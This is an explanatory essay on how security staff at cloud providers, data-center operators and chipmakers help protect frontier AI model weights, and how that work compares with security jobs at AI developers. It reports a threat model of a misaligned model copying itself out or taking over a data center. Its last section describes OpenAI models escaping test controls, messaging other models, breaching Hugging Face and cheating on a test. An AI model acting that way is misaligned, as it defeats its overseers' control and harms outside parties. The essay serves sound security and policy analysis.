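# Security work at cloud providers, data-center operators and chipmakers as protection for frontier AI

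## Where frontier models run and who guards each layer

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their time. The companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train and run them on hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Often another company owns and maintains those chips and guards the building that houses them. Security staff at cloud companies, data-center operators and chipmakers therefore help protect the models. People who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much these jobs achieve compared with security jobs at AI developers or standards bodies. Judging this requires knowing which company controls what.

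Most of this work concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which hold its abilities. RAND (2024), a US policy research organization, explained why a thief would want them. Producing weights takes huge amounts of computing power, data and research. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's design, which they might infer from the weights, and some computing power. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per 750 words or so. In *Security*, a conference talk on data centers and weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) added that a thief can strip out the safety training the developer put in before release.

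The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which helps defenders a little. An outgoing copy is easier to notice than the theft of a few lines of secret code, which an engineer can memorize.

### The machines and the companies

A model runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A server holds several accelerators, and a cluster is many servers wired together so they can work on one model. The chipmaker designs the accelerator and writes its firmware, the low-level software inside it.

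The host is the company that runs the machines. Some hosts are hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Others are neoclouds, a newer kind of cloud company. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) defines neoclouds by their focus on renting out GPUs. CoreWeave was by far the largest neocloud at the time. A host may own its building or rent space from a colocation operator, which supplies the building, power, cooling and guards to several companies that keep their own servers there.

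A single site can involve most of these. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*, relaying a Reuters report, describes a data center in Nueces County, Texas, where Hut 8 is developing the site, the neocloud Lambda will rent out the computing power, Nvidia makes the GPUs, and Anthropic is the customer whose model would run there.

### How host and customer divide the work

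Cloud companies call their division of security work with customers "shared responsibility". Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon secures everything from the virtualization layer, the software that splits a physical server among customers, down to the building itself. The customer secures the operating system of its rented machine, its applications, its firewall settings and its data. Each side patches the software in its own layers.

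How AWS and its customers divide security work depends on the product. A customer that rents plain machines has a lot to configure and update. With a managed storage service, AWS also runs the operating system and platform, so the customer manages only its data, encryption options and access permissions. AWS is always responsible for physical protection, which customers check mainly through the compliance documents it provides.

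Some developers instead rent bare metal, which means whole physical servers without the host's virtualization software. The host still controls the building and the hardware, and usually a separate network for managing the servers.

### The path of one set of weights

When a developer trains a model on a rented cluster, the weights sit in the accelerators' memory and change with every step. Patel and Nishball describe three networks in such a cluster. The backend network carries the heavy traffic between accelerators, and the frontend network connects the servers to storage and the internet. Staff use the third, the management network, to monitor temperatures and power draw and to reinstall operating systems. It reaches the management controller in each server, a small computer that lets staff control the machine remotely even when its main system is off. Despite its modest speed, the management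 network is important for security because a person who can reinstall a server's operating system can decide what software the server runs.

The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, and sends it over the frontend network to storage. The host runs the storage machines, and the developer decides who may read the files. The number of copies grows at this stage because researchers want to test and adjust the model. Thiergart observed in May 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, outside any data center. RAND considers a forgotten, weakly guarded copy enough to undo good security everywhere else.

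Encryption protects the stored files, and a developer may hold its own keys. That does less to exclude the host than it may seem to. When a customer adapts a model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, and encrypts the result with a key that it manages itself, AWS has the service create a grant that lets Bedrock use the key. Ordinary accelerators compute on decrypted numbers, so something on the host's machines has to be able to decrypt them. (Confidential computing, a hardware protection meant to keep weights unreadable to the host even while the chips use them, aims to change this.)

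After training, the weights go to the machines that answer users' requests. The developer can rent these machines and run its own service on them, with the same division of control as before, or hand the model over to a host that sells access to it. AWS's *Data protection* describes how the second arrangement works on Bedrock. Each AWS region, a geographic area with its own data centers, has one deployment account per model developer, which Amazon's Bedrock team owns and operates. Once the developer has delivered a model, the team copies the developer's software into the account. The developer has no access to the account, to its logs or to what customers type.

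Frontier developers use both branches. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) described Claude running through Anthropic's own service, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, on three makes of chip, to get enough capacity in enough places. The second branch is also sizable. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's total might rise by around 25 percent if it included the machines Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft's customers, which OpenAI does not operationally control.

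The table below follows AWS's division of work and the cluster design that Patel and Nishball describe. A contract for a whole cluster may divide the work differently.

| Layer | Developer rents the machines | Host serves the model itself | Security job at this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Host or colocation operator | Host or colocation operator | Physical security: guards, entry logs, sweeps for hidden devices |
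| Servers and accelerators | Host owns them; chipmaker designs the chips | Same | Hardware security: checking parts on arrival, controlling repair and disposal |
| Firmware and management controllers | Chipmaker and server maker write the code; host installs it | Same | Firmware security: finding flaws, signing and checking updates |
| Networks | Host runs them; developer sets rules for its own machines | Host | Network security: keeping customers and the management network apart |
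| Virtualization layer | Host (absent on bare metal) | Host | Isolation engineering: stopping one customer from reaching another |
| Storage and encryption keys | Host runs the services; developer sets keys and permissions | Host | Key management and access control |
| Operating system and model software | Developer | Host, running a copy of the developer's software | Infrastructure security and monitoring, at the developer or on the host's model-serving team |

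### Secrecy, integrity and availability

A cluster's confidentiality, integrity and availability all need protection, although theft, a breach of confidentiality, gets most of the attention. Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a 2026 policy brief, points out that flaws in very different cloud services can damage any of the three.

Confidentiality means keeping the weights and research methods secret. Thiergart considers the methods harder to protect because a valuable one may be only a couple of lines long.

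Integrity means that training and serving do what the developer intends. An attacker might corrupt the training data or alter the model. Thiergart argues that integrity matters because theft becomes less attractive, and sabotage more so, once a rival has equally good models. If AI systems come to do much of AI research, a lead of weeks might decide a race, and slow, hidden sabotage could use up that lead before anybody notices. That scenario is speculative, but even without it, an attacker who has no use for the weights may still have a reason to break in.

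Availability means the developer can use the cluster when needed, and authorized use means nobody else can. An outsider might hijack accelerators to run their own jobs. Thiergart adds that the AI model itself could be a threat: a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend might try to copy itself out or take control of the data center. She wants security teams to treat such models as a new type of insider, whose authorized access could be used for theft or sabotage. She thinks strong containment could delay human-level systems but could not hold a far more capable one indefinitely.

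Keeping model weights secret can conflict with keeping a service running. At RAND's highest security level, staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault in a running service. This restriction helps protect the weights but can prolong an outage.

### RAND's five security levels

People in this field mostly measure protection for model weights on a scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker. Each level of the scale adds defenses against the attacks that first become realistic for its class of attacker, and includes all the defenses from lower levels.

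| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | A cloud provider's data center; access logs; multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guards and visitor logs; weights kept on servers only; keys in a management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Sweeps for intruders and devices; interfaces that hinder copying; two independent layers of defense |
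| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a fully isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

The last two rows differ in how highly a state prioritizes the attack. RAND associates SL4 with operations that the most capable states can mount more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 with the handful that such a state cares about most. It also words its claim for SL5 more cautiously, saying that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers but that one could "plausibly" claim this of an SL5 system. In 2024, RAND thought that no one could reach SL5 at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

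These are expert judgments, and the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about defending against the most capable states. Some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough, and others thought no system could seriously hinder such an attacker. The scale also covers only theft, copying and imitation of weights. RAND's study did not cover integrity or availability, so a cluster could reach a high level and still be open to sabotage.

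RAND addressed its advice to AI developers, but many of the measures in the right-hand column apply to layers the host controls. A developer in a rented hall can't post the guards, sweep the floor for devices or change how fast data can physically leave the racks, so it depends on its host to do these things.

Developers do not publish where they stand on the scale. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and some were much lower. She was well placed to guess as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want US developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. But her estimate was not backed by a published audit, was a year and a half old by late 2026, and did not grade the developers' hosts separately.

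### Who owns the capacity

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate leaves out some chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, so by its count OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use.

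Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic probably used the equivalent of more than a million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main hosts, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's.

Three other developers are hosted mostly by themselves or their parent company. Google is the clearest example. According to Epoch AI, it held more AI computing power than anyone else at the end of 2025, largely because of TPUs it designed. A Google security engineer may therefore work for the developer, the host and the chip designer at once. Still, about half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and sells Google's own models. Meta mostly uses its own machines, but from late 2025 it signed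 large rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, built its own data centers in Memphis and then became a landlord. In 2026 it rented the whole of its Colossus 1 site to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic together as users of the larger Colossus 2. A person guarding Colossus 1 is therefore on one developer's payroll and protects another developer's models.

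By November 2026, the largest sites mostly followed the rental pattern. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. Colossus 2 is second at about 946 megawatts, and the Stargate site in Abilene, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, is third at about 824. Epoch AI expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure, so the order of the three is uncertain.

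A frontier developer's list of hosts can grow quickly, as Anthropic's has. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reports that the company has dozens of contracts with hosts including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, former cryptocurrency miners and data-center startups. Anthropic's prospectus lists $895.4 billion in commitments for computing and chips through 2045. The Atlantic Council brief warns that some newer AI clouds may lack the mature security operations of the hyperscalers. A developer short of chips has a reason to overlook this risk.

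Some of these arrangements could also end quickly. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* describes Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which are worth up to $120.5 billion and run into 2029. After early 2027, either side may cancel on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expects Anthropic to stay and to want far more. If he is wrong, Claude could move to another company's data centers within three months, and a security engineer who joined SpaceX to protect it would no longer be doing that work.

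## The view that a model is only as safe as the company hosting it

A developer's own precautions offer limited protection when the host owns the machines and guards the building. The clearest case for this view is Oliver Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025). Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that the security of a company's weights is "at most as good as its compute providers' security". He applied this to Anthropic, which runs its Claude models at Amazon, Google and Microsoft and had promised in writing to protect them from certain kinds of thief. Two Anthropic employees, Jason Clinton and Holden Karnofsky, replied in the comments.

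### Habryka's argument

The promise comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. It sorted Anthropic's protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. ASL-3 applied once Anthropic could no longer rule out, for example, that a model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

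For these models, Anthropic said it would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It listed those attackers as hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It left out state programs that target Anthropic specifically. It also left out about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can build new attacks on flaws defenders don't yet know about.

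Anthropic's promise covers "corporate espionage teams" and does not exempt those at the companies that host Claude, so Habryka takes it to include teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He doesn't think they fall under the exception for about ten very capable groups, because a host's team wouldn't need a new kind of attack. He also doubts that anyone could keep the list to ten if Amazon and Google are capable enough to count.

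When Habryka wrote, Amazon and Google offered Claude in many of their cloud regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would too. He infers that copies of the weights are in many ordinary data centers, without the extra precautions of high-security government clouds. His evidence is public product listings, but the inference fits Amazon's arrangement for Bedrock, in which Amazon's own team runs the models.

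Habryka next argues that if a senior executive at a host ordered the theft, the host's team could get physical access to the machines almost at will. The team could alter the entry logs or send a new copy of Claude to a machine it chose. He doubts that Anthropic can watch the cameras or read tamper-proof logs of who enters. Even if Anthropic can, the host could mislead it about where the servers are and what the cameras cover.

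With the machine in its hands, a competent team could then copy the weights out of memory. Habryka cites a white paper in which Anthropic set out what would make this nearly impossible, and says that most of those measures are not standard practice. A commenter disagreed, saying that AWS designs its servers so that none of its staff can read a customer's data. (A later section examines how well hardware can keep a host out.)

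Habryka concluded from these steps that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He objected that its security fell short of what it had promised. He did not think the company was being especially reckless, and he had long considered its security promises unrealistically ambitious.

In a postscript he wrote that he understood Microsoft's data centers to be much less secure than Google's or Amazon's, and guessed that many attackers without a state's abilities could now get at Claude's weights there. He gave no evidence beyond Microsoft's reputation, and said he was not at all confident of the claim.

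### Would a host steal from its customer?

Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50 percent, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6 percent. Both are personal guesses, and the second is hard to check because a successful theft would probably stay secret.

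Karnofsky found the scenario puzzling. He didn't believe these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, and he didn't expect executives to approve such a plan, at least until AI was far more capable. The entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka on Twitter that Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain, and that executives would go to prison. He put the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers at about zero.

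Habryka replied that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests with less to gain. He also described a scenario in which theft would be profitable, where 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stolen weights make having it 10 percent more likely, and the chance of getting caught is under 10 percent. If the 10 percent gain means percentage points, the theft is worth about 3 percent of the company's value on average. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, it is profitable if discovery would cost less than 30 percent of that value. Habryka agreed that theft looked like a bad bet at the time, but he thought this could change within months.

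His calculation depends heavily on the chance of getting caught, and he gives no reason to think that chance is low. The plan needs an executive, a team with physical access and people to use the weights afterward, and any of them could talk. The host would also be stealing from a customer with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on computing. Hodak and Karnofsky have the better argument here, although Karnofsky allows that his answer could change if AI becomes far more capable.

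It is easier to imagine an employee of a partner company misusing access without orders from above. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that came to light in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key for Anthropic's models, and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which they could reach for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took any weights, and the companies labeled data rather than hosting models. But staff at a partner company did go beyond the access they had been given, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

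### Who counts as an insider

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including in the cloud. He said it had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named and would eventually extend the stricter protections of ASL-4 and above to them, but that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even with its executives' help. According to Habryka, Clinton answered privately that a May 2025 policy change addressed the concern, and added some comments off the record.

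Clinton's public reply is therefore less conclusive than it first appears, because Anthropic can apply the same standard everywhere and still exclude some attackers from it. Karnofsky acknowledged that Habryka's scenario was one of the exclusions, and he too pointed to the May 2025 change.

Before May 14, 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from its promise of robust controls were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On that date, in the month it released Claude Opus 4, it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic (2026) describes this change as a minor revision to a footnote. The company defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. It still promised robust controls against insiders without such access.

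Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The weapons risk it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought theft was less likely to lead to this than a universal jailbreak, a trick that broadly defeats a model's safeguards. For models that could automate AI research, it worried mainly that the models might sabotage work inside the company. Karnofsky reasoned similarly. At the current level of capability, he was mostly concerned about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought stopping opportunistic thieves was enough to contain them.

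It is still unclear whether an engineer or executive at Amazon is an "insider" at Anthropic. Habryka said no, and the wording mostly supports him. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and its changelog justified the exclusion by citing the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". Anthropic also addressed hosts separately, requiring itself to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the standard. Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual.

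Karnofsky pointed to a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that seemed to fit his broader reading of "insider." He also thought the category made sense in practice, because anyone with authorized access is hard to defend against, wherever they work, and a company already has selfish reasons to keep that group small and vetted. RAND's 2024 report on model weights doesn't settle whether insiders include people other than employees. Another commenter searched it and found one phrase that seemed to include them, but nearly every other passage on insiders mentioned only employees.

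The number of people the promise leaves out depends on the definition of "sophisticated insider". Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the people he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted the higher figure. He expected people inside Anthropic to outnumber the outsiders who met the definition, and did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights. Habryka was counting anyone who could get to the machines, while Karnofsky was counting only people with permission to handle the weights.

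When Habryka quoted the footnote back to him, Karnofsky said that he had indeed been thinking of authorized access to weights. He was not sure, even after asking around, why the text referred to "systems that process" them. The three readings treat a host's staff differently:

| Who is a "sophisticated insider"? | Host staff who can only reach the machines | Host staff with authorized access to weights |
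|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people (Habryka) | Anthropic promised protection | Anthropic promised protection |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to systems that process weights | Excluded | Excluded |
| Anyone, at any company, with authorized access to weights (Karnofsky) | Anthropic promised protection | Excluded |

With Karnofsky's clarification, the promise therefore again covered most of the people Habryka was worried about. Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected even against partners' employees with physical access but no authorization, though he said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought such strong protection was unlikely. He now put the number of people with both motive and opportunity in the hundreds, or perhaps only the tens. He was about 75 percent confident that a neutral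 judge would prefer his reading of the policy.

The argument over wording matters for whether Anthropic kept its promise, but it has little bearing on whether the weights were safe, because excluding a person from a policy does not stop that person. Both sides offered impressions of how safe the weights were. Clinton and Karnofsky had better access to the facts but could not share them.

Another objection in the thread holds whichever reading is right. Criminal hackers typically break in by taking over an insider's account, so it is hard to see how a standard that excludes the people with the most access can fully protect against criminals who use those people's accounts. The same reasoning applies to a host, since an outsider who takes over an administrator's account at a cloud company doesn't need any executive's approval.

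### The policy now in force

During the exchange, Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. That version, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, does not list attackers, define an insider or mention cloud hosts. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, and now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk.

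Some of Anthropic's new recommendations still affect hosts indirectly. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that every frontier developer reach roughly RAND's SL4, the second-highest level. But it adds that companies under a credible shared safety regime don't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, developers following the recommendation could ignore Habryka's scenario, even if a host's team could still physically copy the weights. Anthropic also says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own.

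Anthropic recommends that, for models at the same level of capability, developers ensure that even malicious insiders with the highest access gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. It says developers should restrict employees and contractors, up to the chief executive, but doesn't say whether this includes a host's staff, so the question that Habryka and Karnofsky argued over remains open.

Details about hosts would now have to come from Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The reports must describe Anthropic's security measures and discuss how well they work, but Anthropic may redact sensitive details about the organizations it works with. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, checks major deployment partnerships against the policy and decides what unclear passages mean. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency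 but notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Outsiders cannot learn from the policy whether Amazon's staff could copy Claude.

### From the argument to a career

Habryka's post gives no career advice. A reader could infer from it that people who want to protect frontier models should take security jobs at the companies that host them, but only by adding several premises that Habryka did not argue for.

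Habryka claims that a model can be *at most* as secure as its host, which doesn't imply that the host is currently the weakest point. Better security at Amazon doesn't help while there is a poorly guarded copy of the model on a researcher's laptop. Improving the host's security helps only when the developer's own security is already close to the host's level.

When a model runs at several hosts, the value of security work depends on which host it protects. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 1 percent at one host and 4 percent at another. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 5 percent a year. Halving the risk at the safer host lowers that to about 4.5 percent, while halving it at the weaker host lowers it to about 3 percent. An attacker who can choose between them will go to the weaker one, in which case work at the safer host achieves nothing. Habryka's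 argument is therefore a reason to take a job at whichever host guards a valuable copy worst, and that host may not be well known.

How much a host's security team can help also depends on who the thief is. In Habryka's main scenario, the host's own leaders order the theft, and a security engineer at the host works for them. That engineer might help by designing systems in which no small group can act unseen, or by reporting the plan. But hardware that shuts out the host and checks by the developer or an outside auditor are stronger remedies. A host's security team is much better placed to stop outside hackers and employees acting alone. Habryka's postscript about Microsoft and the objection about stolen accounts concern such threats, so they support the career inference better than his main scenario does, though the postscript has the least evidence of any part of his post.

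The inference also depends on better security being good. Habryka wrote that he didn't know whether good security at Anthropic was good or bad for the world. A commenter replied with two reasons it might be bad. First, a company may hesitate to spend $100 billion on training a model if competitors can steal it, so weak security could slow the race to build more powerful AI. Second, if a developer builds a dangerous model in secret, other countries could examine stolen weights and step in before it is too late. The commenter called this a terrible substitute for proper auditing but doubted that anything better would arrive soon.

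Neither reason is strong enough to make theft look desirable. A thief could strip out a model's safeguards and misuse it rather than just inspect it. A competitor who steals a model catches up, which could speed up the race. The doubt is still serious for anyone considering this work, but it applies as much to a security job at Anthropic as to one at Amazon.

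## The view that the AI developer's own security team matters most

Some people favor security jobs at developers mainly because the developer decides how secure a model is, within the limits set by its host. The developer decides who may handle the weights, which machines the weights go to and how much the host can see.

In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver calls security work at a frontier developer "the most direct way" to work on the problems she thinks most need people. These problems include protecting model weights from theft and catching AI systems that run without permission. Chaver works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and describes her research as relatively shallow. She also thinks the success of outside groups building security tools depends heavily on whether developers can easily adopt those tools. If so, a developer's security staff influence which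 outside ideas get used.

### What the developer decides

When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it named several measures for guarding model weights. Two-party authorization requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, and change management requires staff to review and record changes to important systems. Anthropic also restricted which programs could run on employees' computers, since an attacker may get in through one of those programs.

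It also capped how fast data could leave. Because model weights are so large, a cap gives the security team time to notice a theft. At 100 megabits per second, for example, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 44 hours. A host can sell tools for all of this, but only the developer can decide which of its researchers need the weights, or refuse a team that wants a faster connection.

Developers also put limits on their hosts. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis write that frontier developers rent bare metal from neoclouds, insist on "zero trust", and generally give the operator only read-only access to its own systems. Under zero trust, a system checks every request, even one from inside its own network. Read-only access presumably lets the operator's staff see that a machine has failed but not change its settings.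 The three present these limits as a sensible response to poor security at many neoclouds, where their tests had found ways for one customer to reach another.

Anthropic has described a stricter limit, which it calls Confidential Inference. Data stay encrypted except inside servers verified as trustworthy. In principle, the developer can withhold the decryption key from any server that fails verification, regardless of who owns the data center.

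A developer's security team can also affect many hosts at once. Nanos and colleagues report that security chiefs at newer AI companies now take part in negotiations with cloud providers, because every new provider brings more subcontractors to check. Anthropic uses several hosts, and if its team could get one good security condition into every hosting contract, that might do more than an engineer at any single host could. It isn't clear how often developers win such conditions, and a developer that urgently needs chips is in a poor position to insist.

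The argument is weaker when the host serves the model itself. On Bedrock, for example, the developer can only decide whether to hand over its model and on what terms. In addition, the SemiAnalysis claim about read-only access concerns neoclouds, whereas Anthropic's main hosts are Amazon and Google.

### What 80,000 Hours recommends

Career advice mostly favors developers too. The main example is *AI security*, a 2026 review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find careers that do good. The review covers three kinds of work: defending AI from outside attackers, stopping AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, and checking that companies and governments follow rules about AI. 80,000 Hours recommends the field mainly to people who already have security experience, and considers frontier AI companies especially good places to work on defending AI from outside attackers.

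Its list of established top organizations has six entries. The first is frontier AI companies, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as examples. The others are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK's AI Security Institute, a RAND center, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and the security startup Irregular. A second list has nine smaller organizations, including the research groups METR and Redwood Research and the SL5 Task Force. Neither list includes cloud providers, colocation operators or chipmakers as such, though xAI and Google DeepMind's parent company are hosts as well as developers.

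The omission is only weak evidence against working at a host. It suggests that 80,000 Hours didn't see cloud companies or chipmakers as leading employers for this work. But 80,000 Hours doesn't compare the impact of a security job at Amazon with that of one at Anthropic. Even for the six established entries, it says only that they are "generally stronger", depending on the available roles and the applicant's experience.

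One possible reason for leaving hosts out is that they already have many security staff. 80,000 Hours writes that many AI security jobs look like "conventional cybersecurity with AI tools", which it calls useful but "much less neglected". That remark is about a type of work rather than a type of employer. It could describe a routine job at OpenAI, and it doesn't obviously describe an engineer who protects the machines that run Claude. Another possible reason is that a hyperscaler hires security staff for its whole business, so an applicant can't tell much from its name about whether a job would involve frontier models.

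Other parts of the review make hosts look more important. 80,000 Hours lists network security as a valuable skill because it protects model weights and data centers, and its reading list includes a paper on data-center security. It also says demand is most acute in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and for the rare people with both deep security experience and a real understanding of machine learning. Verification here means confirming compliance with an agreement on AI, for example with chips that can prove their identity and location. Cloud companies and chipmakers employ people with these skills.

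A shortage of experienced security staff doesn't determine where they should work. 80,000 Hours tells them to start applying right away, which for a cloud engineer would usually mean leaving for an organization on the list. Chaver also names hyperscalers as a source of the mid-career engineers the field most lacks. Yet she hopes that people with hardware experience will develop security mechanisms for data centers rather than new monitoring software for AI developers. Those mechanisms are of little use until a chipmaker builds them or a host installs them, and both need staff who understand them.

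Chaver estimates that about 120 people have made significant contributions to her priority problems, equal to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. She counted work aimed at existential risk, so her figure is of little use for estimating how many people already guard data centers as an ordinary job. Her estimate is a stronger reason to work on these problems at all than to choose a developer over a host.

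### How the advice has changed

Earlier advice treated large technology companies mostly as places to learn. In *Information security careers for GCR [global catastrophic risk] reduction* (2019), Zabel and Muehlhauser argued that leading AI projects would need highly skilled security teams. They thought a team member might also influence the project more generally, for example by supporting work to prevent accidents as well as misuse. An engineer at a hosting company has much less chance to do that. Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that the best place to train was a top industry team, such as Google's, or perhaps a government agency, but noted that the people they had consulted disagreed.

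Jarrah Bloomfield gave similar advice in a January 2023 review for 80,000 Hours. He suggested spending the first few years at an organization with mature security, often a technology or finance company, and then moving to one that does important work, such as an AI lab. That April, *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) announced that 80,000 Hours had made information security one of its highest-ranked paths, partly because people at key organizations, particularly AI labs, often said these jobs were very important but hard to fill.

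Bloomfield also wrote that the good a security worker does depends heavily on whether their organization does important work. A company that stores and runs Claude can now reasonably claim to meet that test, at least for the teams that guard the relevant machines. He also warned that many organizations employ security staff mainly to satisfy regulations and that these staff often find they make little difference, a warning that applies to any large employer.

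80,000 Hours' *AI hardware* (2023) was less enthusiastic about jobs at chipmakers and cloud providers. 80,000 Hours thought they could be valuable "mainly for developing career capital", meaning skills, connections and credentials, and warned that they could unintentionally speed up AI progress. This advice was for hardware experts in general, and the warning applies much more to an engineer who makes chips faster than to one who finds security flaws in their firmware. 80,000 Hours also counted safety-oriented work inside industry and prototyping new hardware security features among the useful things experts could do.

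By 2026, 80,000 Hours no longer advised people to train at a large technology company first. It now suggests that people early in their careers specialize quickly, join a research fellowship or work at a leading research organization, and start as soon as possible because the field is "unusually time-sensitive". It hasn't given the large technology companies that host frontier AI a new role in its advice.

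### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence for both views. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal tests of their hacking ability. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they were mainly trying to cheat on the test.

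The problem began in OpenAI's own research environment. In late May, an internal team saw a model reach the internet without permission and exchange unauthorized messages with other models. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but on-call staff decided the tests could continue. In early July, the models' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected system and the tests resumed, but the leaders who handled the outage didn't understand the significance of the earlier messages. Within days, the models found another way out of the research environment.

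OpenAI also ran these tests without the protections around its public products and without its system for monitoring models' written reasoning. In later tests of the same kind, adding ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

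These results may overstate how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI ran the trials itself and already knew what to look for. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze only the events of July 7 to 13. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings in May and June.

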